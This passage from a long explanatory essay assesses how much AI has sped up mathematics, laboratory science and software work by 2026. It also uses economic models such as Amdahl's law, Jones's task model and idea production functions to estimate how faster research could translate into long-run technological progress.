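That release, in October 2026, contained the 722 manuscripts. OpenAI credited them to itself and named no human authors. Liu reports that they came from about 4,000 attempted problems and fall into 372 families of related results. About half had not been verified at release. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three for a sign error and revised fourteen. An AI checker that Liu helped build then found mistakes in eleven of OpenAI's preprints, though a mistake does not necessarily make a paper's main result false.

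The figure of 4,000 is useful because companies have usually announced only their successes. When OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August, a researcher there acknowledged that other attempts had failed. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the company did not disclose how many had failed, what those failures had cost, or how much guidance people had given. But the October figures give a success rate of 18% (722 divided by 4,000) only if each manuscript covers one problem and the unverified half are all correct.

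OpenAI's best-known claim concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September it published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, with a proof that smooth flows can break down in a finite time. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported it as solved, though with controversy. Liu objects that the proof adds an outside force to the equations, and so leaves open whether a smooth flow could break down without one. The official problem accepts a breakdown with a suitably smooth force, so the dispute is partly about which version matters. Critics also question whether the Lean statement matches the written one.

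Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that the 166-page proof by OpenAI's system was technically correct but had learned very little from it. People had also been getting close to a solution. If they would have finished within a year, the system brought the result forward by less than a year, however long the problem had been open.

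The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has had the most thorough computer check. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that determines how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean.

A day later, the organisation that develops Lean and the one behind its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran several independent checkers, two of which have a formal proof that they can't accept a false argument. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Alpöge also claims the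 generalised hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions, but IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a certificate only for the classical one.

Nobody, including Alpöge, fully understands the proof yet. He chose the general approach, and Claude supplied technical steps in areas he had not mastered. In one example from IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude suggested how long to make a chain of transformations in the argument. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof is evidence of what a person can do with AI, but because an expert spent weeks directing the search, it does not show that Claude would have found the proof alone.

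The table separates what computers have checked from what mathematicians have checked. It draws on Liu's history of the field and the later reports. Isabelle is a proof checker similar to Lean.

| Result (2026) | Computer check | Expert check |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance disproof, OpenAI, May | Yes, in a later Lean version | Nine mathematicians verified and explained it |
| Jacobian conjecture disproof, Alpöge with Claude, July | Yes, in Isabelle | The mathematician Terence Tao explained it |
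| Ten results, OpenAI, August | Yes, in Lean | No peer review when announced |
| Navier–Stokes with a force, OpenAI, September | Yes, but critics question the formal statement | Mathematicians think it correct but hard to learn from |
| 722 manuscripts, OpenAI, October | About half unverified at release | Incomplete; three withdrawn, fourteen revised |
| Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge with Claude, November | Yes, with several independent checkers | Nobody fully understands it yet |
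| Generalised Riemann hypothesis, same release | Not covered by the joint certificate | None reported |
| Navier–Stokes without a force, Buckmaster and Alpöge with AI, November | No independent check; numerical part unreleased | None reported |

The Lean certificates remove most doubt about whether the steps follow, though SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that mathematicians still had to check the formal statements of the August results. The certificates also can't show where the ideas came from. Liu reports that researchers in the relevant fields raised the possibility that key ideas in the August results came from their unpublished work, in which case people did part of the work credited to "AI alone".

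The software around a model also affects the result, which makes "AI alone" harder to define. In one of Liu's examples, GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of a known theorem even with an expert's guidance, but a system that runs many copies of the same model as a research group found one in 20 hours without help. Liu's group builds these systems and selected the examples, so the examples don't show how often this happens. They do suggest that when a model fails a test without such software, the result may underestimate what the model could do.

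AI may already be past parity at answering questions that mathematicians have written down. A quarter of Bloom's 68 problems were solved in about three months, and mathematicians without AI are very unlikely to have come near that rate. But the easiest problems may have been solved first, so the rate may not last. The list also exists only because people spent decades thinking of problems worth solving.

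### Laboratory science

In laboratory science, AI without people usually gets no result, because someone has to do the experiment. Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, looked for drugs to treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It read the literature, proposed that a drug might help if it made certain cells in the retina better at clearing debris, and suggested which drugs to test. People ran the experiments on cells. Robin then analysed the data and proposed the next round, which led to ripasudil, which some doctors already prescribe for glaucoma.

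Google's Co-Scientist, which runs tournaments between hypotheses, divides the work in a similar way. It suggested existing drugs that might work against a form of leukaemia, and researchers tested them on cancer cells in the laboratory. Both systems can save a lot of reading and planning time, but much work remains between a result in cells and the clinical trials that would show whether patients benefit.

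A fair comparison in biology could have the same technicians carry out instructions from both an AI and a group of scientists. The technicians would add no ideas of their own and would not know which side had sent the instructions. Each side would get the same number of experiments, and other laboratories would try to replicate the findings. This would show whether AI is as good as biologists at deciding what to do, but it would not show parity in Cotra's sense, because the laboratory would still stop if all the people were removed.

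### Time horizons and other indirect measures

Direct tests are expensive, so most claims about AI's independence rely on indirect measures. The best known is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes them. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their success rates, which fall as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

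This works only if the set contains tasks that the model usually fails. Suppose the longest tasks take people two days and a model completes 70% of them. The curve then reaches 50% beyond the longest task, where there are no data, and one extra failure could move the estimate by many hours. The strongest models of 2026 are in roughly this position. METR could add longer tasks, but it would have to pay a skilled person for a month to time each month-long task.

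Even a time horizon of a month would be weak evidence about whether AI can do open-ended research. Most of METR's tasks have a definite goal that a program can check, so they are more like the benchmarks of Chen and colleagues than the two NeurIPS questions. Six days was plenty of time for Claude Opus 4.8 to do the engineering on those questions, but its papers still failed.

Company records cover more realistic work, but people are still involved in it. In OpenAI's records, AI succeeded without human help on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, but researchers chose the tasks and decided what to do with the results. By Anthropic's index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, but people supervised the tasks that the index covers. To test whether Claude can do this work alone, Anthropic could let it do a random sample of those tasks without supervision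 for a month. People who didn't know which tasks were in the sample could then compare the results with those of the supervised tasks.

### Where each field stands

No field is currently at a single stage, because AI does some parts of the work much better than others. The table therefore divides AI research and mathematics into two parts each. Its placements are judgements based on incomplete evidence.

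| Kind of research | What AI has done with little or no help | Probable stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI research with a fixed score | Beat experts' ideas on seven habits, though the experts couldn't revise theirs | Past parity in the search for methods, with people choosing the goals |
| Open-ended AI research | All of the engineering, but two papers that experts rejected | Useful to researchers, barely adequate at best |
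| Answering posed mathematical problems | Several important open problems, some with computer-checked proofs | Adequate, possibly past parity |
| Choosing and explaining mathematics | Very little that mathematicians have learned from | Below parity; adequacy depends on what counts as progress |
| Laboratory biology | Hypotheses and data analysis, with people running the experiments | Useful to researchers, not adequate |

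## How to turn faster tasks into an estimate for whole projects

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about programs of which only part can run faster, gives a first estimate of how much a project speeds up when AI does only some of its tasks faster:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the project's time that people used to spend on the work AI accelerates, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. In the ten-step project, p was 0.8 and s was 20, so the speed-up was 4.2. However large s gets, the speed-up can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p).

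The formula can also be used to check the gains people report. If someone is four times as productive with AI, the tasks they use it for must previously have filled at least 75% of their time, because even if AI made those tasks instant, the rest of their work would take as long as before. For the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff estimated, the minimum share is about 92%. AI is unlikely to cover that much of a job that includes meetings and waiting for results.

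Timing the work after AI has arrived gives the wrong value for p. Suppose a project takes 60 days of analysis and 40 days in the laboratory, and AI cuts the analysis to 3 days. The project now takes 43 days, a speed-up of 2.3. Someone who timed the project at this point would find that analysis takes only 7% of the time, put 0.07 into the formula and get a speed-up of less than 1.1.

Amdahl's law assumes that the project keeps the same steps in the same amounts, but researchers adjust. If analysis takes almost no time, they do more of it, and if they can think harder about each experiment, they may need fewer experiments.

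### Thinking in place of experiments

Economists describe this kind of adjustment with a formula in which research output R depends on experiments C and thinking L:

R = [aC^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

The number a is the weight on experiments, and r determines the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − r). In AI research, C would mostly be computing power.

When C and L both equal 1, R is also 1. If experiments (C) then stay fixed while thinking (L) grows without limit, a negative r makes L^r shrink towards zero, and R approaches a ceiling of a^(1/r). With a at 0.5, an r of −1 gives an elasticity of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.5^(−1), or 2. An r of −0.25 gives an elasticity of 0.8 and a ceiling of 0.5^(−4), or 16. There is no ceiling at an elasticity of 1 or more. The table shows the multiple of output for different amounts of thinking, all with a at 0.5.

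| Elasticity | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, with L as s and 1 − a as p.

The rows for 0.8, 0.9 and 1 are nearly the same in the second column but very different in the last. A study of a field with ten times as much thinking would have to distinguish a 2.7-fold gain from a 3.2-fold one to determine whether the eventual limit is 16-fold or doesn't exist. Nobody can measure research output that precisely, so confident forecasts of the distant future have little support, whether they are optimistic or sceptical. Showing that experiments matter doesn't show that they will limit progress to a small multiple, because they also matter at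 an elasticity of 0.8, where the limit is 16-fold. For thinking alone to make a field 100 times as productive, the elasticity must be at least about 0.87, and even at 0.9 this would take about 2 million times as much thinking.

The ceiling also depends on the weight a. At an elasticity of 0.5, it is 1 ÷ a, which gives 5 in a field where experiments have a weight of 0.2 and 1.25 in a field where they have a weight of 0.8.

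Running more copies of an AI also doesn't increase research output proportionally. In *Does AI speed up research?*, futureecon and Iyer describe a model by two METR researchers in which an AI agent is like an apple-picking robot that can reach only the lower branches. In March 2026, agents seemed able to find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work. Running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth, because the second run mostly found the same improvements.

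### Jones's model of research

Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that people should talk about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and what else limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) turned this into a calculation of how much faster a field progresses, per dollar of research spending, as AI improves.

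In Jones's model, research consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some. A laboratory with a fixed budget uses people or machines for each task, whichever is cheaper, and divides its money to get the most progress. That progress depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how good they are at those tasks, and how strongly the slow tasks hold back the rest, which is determined by the elasticity between tasks. In his main examples, Jones sets this elasticity at 0.5 and assumes that machines and other non-labour costs take a third of the budget, roughly their share in official statistics.

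If machines get 1% better at what they already do, progress speeds up by about a third of 1%, in line with their share of spending. If they become infinitely good at it, progress becomes 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law with p at one third would give only 1.5 times. The gain is larger here because the laboratory no longer has to spend a third of its budget on machines and can buy 1.5 times as much human work instead, which raises the speed-up to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

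That still overestimates what AI can do, since intelligence can't replace physical capital such as particle accelerators and buildings. If AI performs only half of the non-labour tasks, infinite intelligence speeds up progress by a factor of 1.44.

AI gains far more by taking over tasks that people do now. With infinitely good AI, the model gives these limits:

| Share of human tasks AI takes over | Greatest speed-up |
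|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast. For that to be possible, AI has to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks. Beyond that point, the productivity it needs falls sharply as it takes over more tasks. At 60% of tasks, machines must become roughly 100 times as productive, and at 80% only about ten times.

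The model applies to Amodei's "country of geniuses", millions of AI copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. In the model, more copies or cleverer ones don't make up for tasks they can't do, so if more than half of the human work in a field has to happen away from a computer, they can't speed the field up tenfold. The model doesn't rule out Amodei's forecast of about a tenfold speed-up in biology, but AI, or robots under its control, would have to take over a little more than half of what biologists do.

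These limits depend heavily on the elasticity. If AI took over half of the human tasks, the maximum speed-up would be 9 times at an elasticity of 0.5 and 243 times at 0.8. Jones chose 0.5 mainly because of an earlier study in which he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated the elasticity for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about 0.5. That study compared teams made up of different people, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. Better evidence would come from experiments that give research teams different amounts of AI help and measure the results, and he suggests designing AI benchmarks to allow such experiments.

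### Ten years to a drug

These formulas all give a single speed-up, but research can improve in two largely independent ways. Delay, the time one result takes from start to finish, can fall, and throughput, the number of results a field produces each year, can rise.

Suppose a new drug takes three years of discovery and seven years of trials. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the whole project takes 0.3 + 7 = 7.3 years instead of 10, making it about 1.4 times as fast. Suppose instead that AI picks better candidates, so that 20% of them succeed in trials rather than 10%. Each drug still takes 10 years, but the same number of trials produces twice as many approvals.

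The next table shows this invented industry over the 20 years after AI arrives. The industry can start trials of 100 candidates a year, and the better success rate applies only to projects that begin after AI arrives.

| What AI changes | Years per drug | Approvals in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 200 |
| Discovery is ten times faster | 7.3 | 200 |
| Twice as many candidates succeed | 10 | 300 |
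| Both | 7.3 | 327 |

Faster discovery alone adds no approvals, because trials were already full, but patients get drugs based on newer science 2.7 years sooner. A higher success rate adds 100 approvals, but none in the first ten years, so anyone who checked after five years would conclude that AI had had no effect. Amdahl's law describes only the delay, not the extra approvals.

### From more code to few more users

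The best measurements of how gains shrink between a task and a finished product come from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared how each pair's output changed over the next 30 weeks.

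Coding activity, measured in commits (saved bundles of related changes), rose by up to 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases, or finished versions, rose by 30%. The increases get smaller from commits to projects to releases, and this pattern is easiest to follow for agents that work alongside a developer in real time.

| Stage | Increase after adopting these agents |
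|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Files changed | 187% |
| Commits | 109% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Projects | 26% |
| Releases | 20% |

The 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases are not strictly comparable, because the figure for releases leaves out agents that work alone on an assigned task. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

Demand has changed even less. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch has not. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or users just haven't found them.

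From the pattern across the stages, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what one stage delivers and the human effort at the next. This is half of Jones's figure, and if the two inputs had equal weight, it would limit the gain at the next stage to 26%, however much code arrived. But the calculation treats human effort at the later stages as fixed. Developers who no longer write much code can spend more time reviewing and testing, so the elasticity over several years may well be higher.

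The estimate for releases is also less reliable than the one for commits. Of the three agents that work alongside developers, only Claude Code was associated with a clear rise in releases (29%), while users of the other two released about as much as before. Developers may also adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period. To check how much this could inflate the estimates, Demirer and colleagues looked at people who had adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found that their commits stayed 23% higher. A bias of that size could not explain a 109% rise in commits, but it would matter more for the smaller effect on releases.

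Some of the missing gain is probably lost in review. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a survey of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the software vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than the developers' output.

### Biomedicine and its waiting times

Blekhman argues that thinking is not the bottleneck in biomedicine because everything else takes so long. A grant application takes 12 to 18 months and may fail. Recruiting patients for a study can take years. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and for some diseases researchers then have to wait for the mice to grow old. Ethics boards, biosafety committees and university lawyers each add months. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project's time, doing both 100 times faster shortens the project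 by just under 5%.

The 5% figure is illustrative rather than measured, and it leaves out the time lost to bad ideas. Forming a hypothesis may take two weeks, but if the hypothesis is wrong, the two years of mouse work that follow are mostly wasted. Better thinking could save those two years, even though thinking takes up little of the project's time.

Many of Blekhman's examples also delay projects more than they reduce throughput. A laboratory that waits a year for a grant normally has other projects to work on, so it loses less than a year's output. Shortages of patients, animals and reviewers are more serious, because they limit how many projects can run at once.

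### Where judgement comes in

Agrawal and colleagues divide research into choosing a question, finding an idea, designing something to test and testing it. In their model, output is the product of the four stages' productivities, so doubling any one of them doubles output. This corresponds to an elasticity of 1, which means the model has no ceiling of the kind Jones describes. But some of the productivities are probabilities, which can't exceed 1, and this limits how much they can improve. If one in ten of the molecules a team tests already works, better designs can raise its output at most tenfold.

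They expect people to remain necessary at every stage. An algorithm can list hundreds of anomalies in a dataset, but someone has to pick the few worth explaining. Where data are scarce, someone has to guess at an explanation. Drug designers have to weigh how well a drug works against how safe it is, and whoever reads the trial results has to decide whether an effect is large enough to matter to patients.

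Some evidence supports this view. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study of specialist laboratories that hired more biologists to check and interpret AlphaFold's predictions. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) mentions a physicist who, while supervising a coding agent, noticed that a calculation made no physical sense although it had passed every numerical test. The two AI-written conference papers that experts rejected failed in much the same way. Still, Agrawal and colleagues treat the need for human judgement as a working assumption for the next ten years or so, and they don't rule out that AI will acquire that judgement.

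Human judgement could also be indispensable without slowing progress much. Suppose it makes up 20% of the tasks people do now and AI takes over the other 80%. With Jones's figures, progress could still become up to 56 times as fast. The speed-up depends on how large a share of the work judgement is, which nobody has measured.

### Ways around the bottlenecks

Optimists reply that AI can ease the bottlenecks themselves, for example by choosing better experiments. In the formula for research output, an experiment that is twice as informative counts as two. AI that doubled the value of every experiment would therefore double the ceiling, from 2 to 4 at an elasticity of 0.5. At that elasticity, though, output would rise by only a third if the amount of thinking stayed the same. Biologists already use AlphaFold's predictions to decide which proteins to study in the laboratory, according to futureecon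 and Iyer.

A laboratory can test how much better AI chooses. A reader commenting on Blekhman's essay suggests that a laboratory using a system like Robin should also test two or three of the candidates the system ranked low. If these work as often as the ones it ranked high, the ranking has added nothing. The reader also notes that Robin's laboratory replaced some of the materials the system had proposed with ones that were quicker to get, so practical limits had changed the experiment before it began.

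Simulation can replace some experiments. Laboratories had worked out the structures of some 170,000 proteins in about 50 years, and biologists can now look up predicted structures for more than 200 million. Futureecon and Iyer also describe simulated survey respondents, which researchers built from interviews with 1,052 people. The simulations matched people's answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. That may be accurate enough for a pilot study, but it falls far short of predicting how a country will respond to a new tax.

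A project on capturing carbon dioxide from the air had less success. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to search for suitable materials. Agrawal and colleagues recount that critics said the selected materials would not bind the gas well enough. One of the scientists answered that the aim had been to test methods, not to choose materials. Simulation seems to work best in areas such as proteins, where there are decades of real experiments to train and check it.

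Automated laboratories would shorten the waiting. A San Francisco start-up called Capable claims to go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman cites the company in support of his own view, because only one of its platform's six parts designs drugs. Much of the speed came from having its own animal facility, protocols approved in advance and vets on standby. But the example also supports the optimists, since it suggests that money and planning can remove delays that seem unavoidable, although Capable's approach doesn't shorten the years of clinical trials that follow.

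The last reply is that people will reorganise their work around AI. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood's account of the software study, Demirer recommends smaller teams and more people on late stages such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. Blekhman agrees that the gains come from reorganisation. He recalls that companies invested heavily in computers for more than a decade before productivity rose in the late 1990s, once they had changed how they worked. So the two sides disagree more about how soon the bottlenecks can move than about whether they can.

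In the drug example, reorganisation could save nearly as much time as the AI. Making discovery ten times faster would save 2.7 years, and quicker approvals and recruitment would save another two if they cut the trials from seven years to five. With both, a drug would take 5.3 years instead of 10.

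## How to turn more research effort into a rate of progress

Halving the time a project takes is a gain that happens once, and each advance can make the next one harder. To work out what extra research does to progress over decades, economists use an idea production function:

growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, usually measured by TFP, S is research effort, and c is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how strongly growth responds to extra effort. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is below 1, doubling effort less than doubles it, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 2.4, the same effort produces growth only 19% as fast once technology has doubled.

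For growth to stay constant, rising effort has to make up for the rising difficulty. This gives a formula for the long run:

growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of S ÷ β

With λ at 0.75, β at 2.4 and effort growing by 4% a year, technology grows by 1.25% a year.

If β were zero, a constant number of researchers could keep technology growing at a constant rate forever. An OECD review of the debate finds considerable agreement that the data don't fit this pattern. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2021) partly answers the objection that percentages are the wrong measure. It rewrites the equation in steps of fixed size, which get harder to achieve only if β is above 1. In chips, β is about 0.2, so each fixed step has become easier even though each doubling has become harder. For the whole economy, β is well above 1, so both have become harder.

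### Where 0.75 and 2.4 come from

Bloom and colleagues estimate β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of technology. For the US economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year while TFP grew by about 1.5%, so β is a little above 3. The 2017 working paper gives 3.4, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the published version gives 3.1.

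Those estimates assume that λ is 1. Bloom and colleagues tried 0.75 in an appendix to see whether their results would hold if researchers duplicated some of each other's work, and they say there is no consensus on the right value. With λ at 0.75, duplication explains part of the fall in research productivity, and β drops to 2.4.

The ratio of λ to β is nearly the same for both pairs of numbers, 0.32 for the first and 0.31 for the second. This is because research effort has grown fairly smoothly, and smooth growth mostly reveals the ratio rather than the two values separately. A λ of 0.25 with a β of 0.8 would also produce growth of 1.25% a year. To tell these pairs apart, economists would need to see what happens when effort changes suddenly, as it might with AI.

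Even the ratio depends on what counts as research. In the working paper's data on chips, counting only the research most relevant to chip density gives a β of about 0.14, while counting only Intel's gives 0.39. Across crops, β ranges from 7.2 for one measure of corn research to −0.9 for one measure of cotton research. The negative value would mean that ideas about cotton were getting easier to find.

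Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tested methods for estimating these numbers on US productivity, computer chess and other software. They report that often no measure of research input gave a significantly better fit to the data than setting λ to zero, which would mean that effort has no effect. This is probably because the records are too short and noisy to show how much research helps, not because research is useless.

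TFP is a doubtful measure of technology too. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that nobody should use it to measure innovation. Charles Jones makes a smaller correction. US productivity has grown about 1.3% a year since the 1950s, and he attributes roughly 0.3 percentage points of that to better use of people's talents, as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined. If only the remaining 1.0 point comes from ideas, the ratio of λ to β falls from 0.31 to 0.24.

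β may also combine several effects. Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) presents a study of US manufacturers between 1976 and 2018 in which the returns to research rose sharply. The study attributes slow overall growth to innovations going out of date sooner as firms compete. If rivalry is the cause, some of the decline in research productivity depends on how much research everyone is doing at once. In the equation, that would mean a lower λ rather than a higher β.

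### A boost that happens once

Suppose AI doubles research effort overnight, and effort then goes back to growing at 4% a year. With λ at 0.75, technology at first grows 2^0.75, or about 1.7, times as fast. The extra progress soon makes ideas harder to find, so growth slows towards its old rate. Technology ends up 2^(0.75/2.4), or about 1.24, times as high as it would have been without the doubling. A tenfold increase in effort raises growth 5.6-fold at first and eventually roughly doubles the level of technology.

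| Years after the boost | Growth, effort doubled | Technology above trend | Growth, effort up tenfold | Technology above trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1% | 0% | 7.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 7% | 3.2% | 39% |
| 25 | 1.5% | 14% | 2.0% | 67% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 19% | 1.5% | 89% |
| Eventually | 1.25% | 24% | 1.25% | 105% |

So a speed-up that stops growing raises the level of technology but does not keep progress faster. Progress stays faster only if research effort keeps growing faster than before. This applies to many of the gains described so far. If AI makes every researcher four times as productive and then stops improving, the field grows faster for a few decades before returning to near its old growth rate, with a permanently higher level of technology.

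Jones derives a formula for how long half of the extra growth takes to disappear. It gives about 16 years for the doubling and 5 to 6 years for the tenfold boost, which fades sooner because it uses up the easier ideas faster. The time depends heavily on β. In his example, where growth jumps from 1% to 2% a year, half the gain is gone after 14 years if β is 3 but after 203 years if β is 0.2. The chip industry also has a β of 0.2, but chip density grows by 35% a year, so half of the gain from a doubling of growth would be gone in about six years.

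The table assumes that effort keeps growing after the boost. If effort rose tenfold and then stayed there, growth would return to 1.25% after 27 years and keep falling. Without any boost, growth would halve about 33 years after effort stopped rising. Noahpinion predicts a golden age of science that AI might not sustain forever. According to the equation, it could end if data centres stopped expanding and algorithms stopped improving.

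A boost to the level of technology can still matter for a very long time. US income per person has grown 2% a year since 1950, and Jones estimates that population growth, the only source of growth that can last forever in his model, explains about 0.3 points of that. Nearly all the rest came from changes that can't go on indefinitely, such as longer schooling and a larger share of people doing research, yet these changes have sustained growth for more than half a century.

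### Three centuries in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the equation to the decade after AI reaches effort parity, when AI contributes as much research as all human researchers. In their conservative scenario, total effort grows fivefold every year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. They calculate that TFP would rise about 50-fold. At 1.25% growth a year, that rise would take more than 300 years.

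The long-run formula provides a rough check, which is easier to do in multiples than percentages when growth is this fast. A fivefold rise in effort each year eventually multiplies technology by 5^(0.75/2.4) = 1.65 a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply technology by 153, which is too high because growth starts at 1.25% a year and takes about five years to get close to 65%.

The exact solution allows for that delay. If technology starts at 1 and grows by 1.25% in its first year at today's effort, its level after ten years is

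A = [1 + β × 0.0125 × (sum of S^λ over the decade)]^(1/β)

where S also starts at 1. With effort growing continuously, the sum is about 144,700. Multiplying it by 0.03 and adding 1 gives about 4,340, and raising that to the power 1/2.4 gives 33. So the rise is 33-fold, or some 280 years of ordinary progress. Calculating one year at a time, with each year's effort at its end-of-year level, gives 49-fold, which is probably how MacAskill and Moorhouse got their figure. The difference hardly affects their argument, since either answer is far more than a century.

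They also calculate the smallest increase in effort that would bring a century of progress in a decade. Effort would have to jump 21.5-fold at once, because 21.5^0.75 is 10, and then grow by 40% a year to keep up with the rising difficulty, for a 620-fold increase over the decade. If effort grew smoothly instead, they say it would have to roughly double every year. In the continuous calculation, yearly doubling gives only about 80 years of progress, and a full century needs effort to grow 2.2-fold a year. Human research effort has grown by about 4% a year, so increases this large could not happen without AI.

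### Where the fivefold growth comes from

The fivefold figure comes from assuming that the trends of the early 2020s slow down. MacAskill and Moorhouse count growth in the computing power used to train the largest models, about 4.5-fold a year, and improvements in algorithms, which let the same computing power achieve about three times as much each year. Together these made training more than ten times as effective every year.

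Better training can produce a more capable model, or a smaller one that does the same work at lower cost. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the whole gain goes into running more copies. They cite a fall in the price of a million tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, from $20 to about $0.04 in under three years, for a model that was at least as good. They treat this as a roughly tenfold yearly gain in running efficiency. The computing power available to run models was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the number of AI researchers would grow 25-fold each year (10 × 2.5).

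Falling prices probably overstate the gain in efficiency. Prices fall partly because chips get cheaper, which is already counted in the growth in computing power. Genewein and colleagues add that competition between suppliers also pushes prices down, and conservatively estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model to about a third each year.

The conservative scenario allows for most of this. It assumes that training runs have stopped growing for lack of power, that algorithms make AI 2.5 times as efficient each year, and that the computing power for running AI doubles each year, so research effort grows by a factor of 2.5 × 2 = 5 a year. The doubling is the weaker assumption, since a power shortage that stopped training runs from growing might well slow the building of other data centres too. The scenario also assumes that a constant share of the computing power for running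 AI goes to research.

The estimate is too low in one respect, because MacAskill and Moorhouse don't try to quantify improvements in the quality of AI researchers. Companies can use better training to make models cleverer as well as more numerous, and a few very good researchers can be worth more than many average ones. In their aggressive scenario, research effort grows 25-fold a year, and the equation gives a rise in TFP of more than 3,700-fold in ten years. It is hard to know what such a rise would mean, so it is better to treat the result as a sign that the equation isn't useful for growth that fast.

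### What happens with other numbers

The next table repeats the continuous calculation with one change at a time. In the three rows that change λ, β also changes so that the equation still roughly matches past growth.

| Assumption | Rise in technology in ten years | Years at the ordinary pace |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.75, β = 2.4, effort grows 5-fold a year | 33-fold | 280 |
| No duplication: λ = 1, β = 3.1 | 54-fold | 320 |
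| More duplication: λ = 0.5, β = 1.6 | 15-fold | 220 |
| Much more duplication: λ = 0.25, β = 0.8 | 2.9-fold | 90 |
| Ideas get harder to find faster: β = 5 | 6.2-fold | 150 |
| As hard as in corn: β = 7.2 | 3.7-fold | 110 |
| Computing power stops growing: effort grows 2.5-fold a year | 4.8-fold | 130 |
| Effort grows 5-fold a year for five years, then stops | 6.0-fold | 140 |
| Effort only doubles each year | 2.8-fold | 80 |

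The prediction of a century of progress in a decade holds under most of these changes, because effort grows so fast that it outpaces the rising difficulty. Even a β of 7.2, three times the usual figure, only makes the prediction borderline. If the world stopped increasing its spending on hardware but chips kept getting cheaper, Genewein and colleagues' estimates imply that effort would still grow about fourfold a year, enough for roughly 230 years of progress in the decade.

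Severe duplication is a bigger threat, and λ is the number economists know least about. λ may be higher for AI than for people. MacAskill and Moorhouse read Ekerdt and Wu as showing that about half of the apparent duplication comes from hiring less able researchers, whereas extra copies of an AI would be as able as the first. But Bloom and colleagues weight researchers by their wages, so their measure of effort already allows for some of the decline in ability. Copies of one model may also duplicate more work than people do, like the apple-picking robots in the last section.

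Rapid growth in research effort could also lower λ. Bloom and colleagues point out that duplication is likely to be worse when research effort doubles within a year than when it doubles gradually. Their estimates describe an economy in which research effort took more than a decade to double, whereas in the conservative scenario it doubles about every five months.

### Effort far beyond past experience

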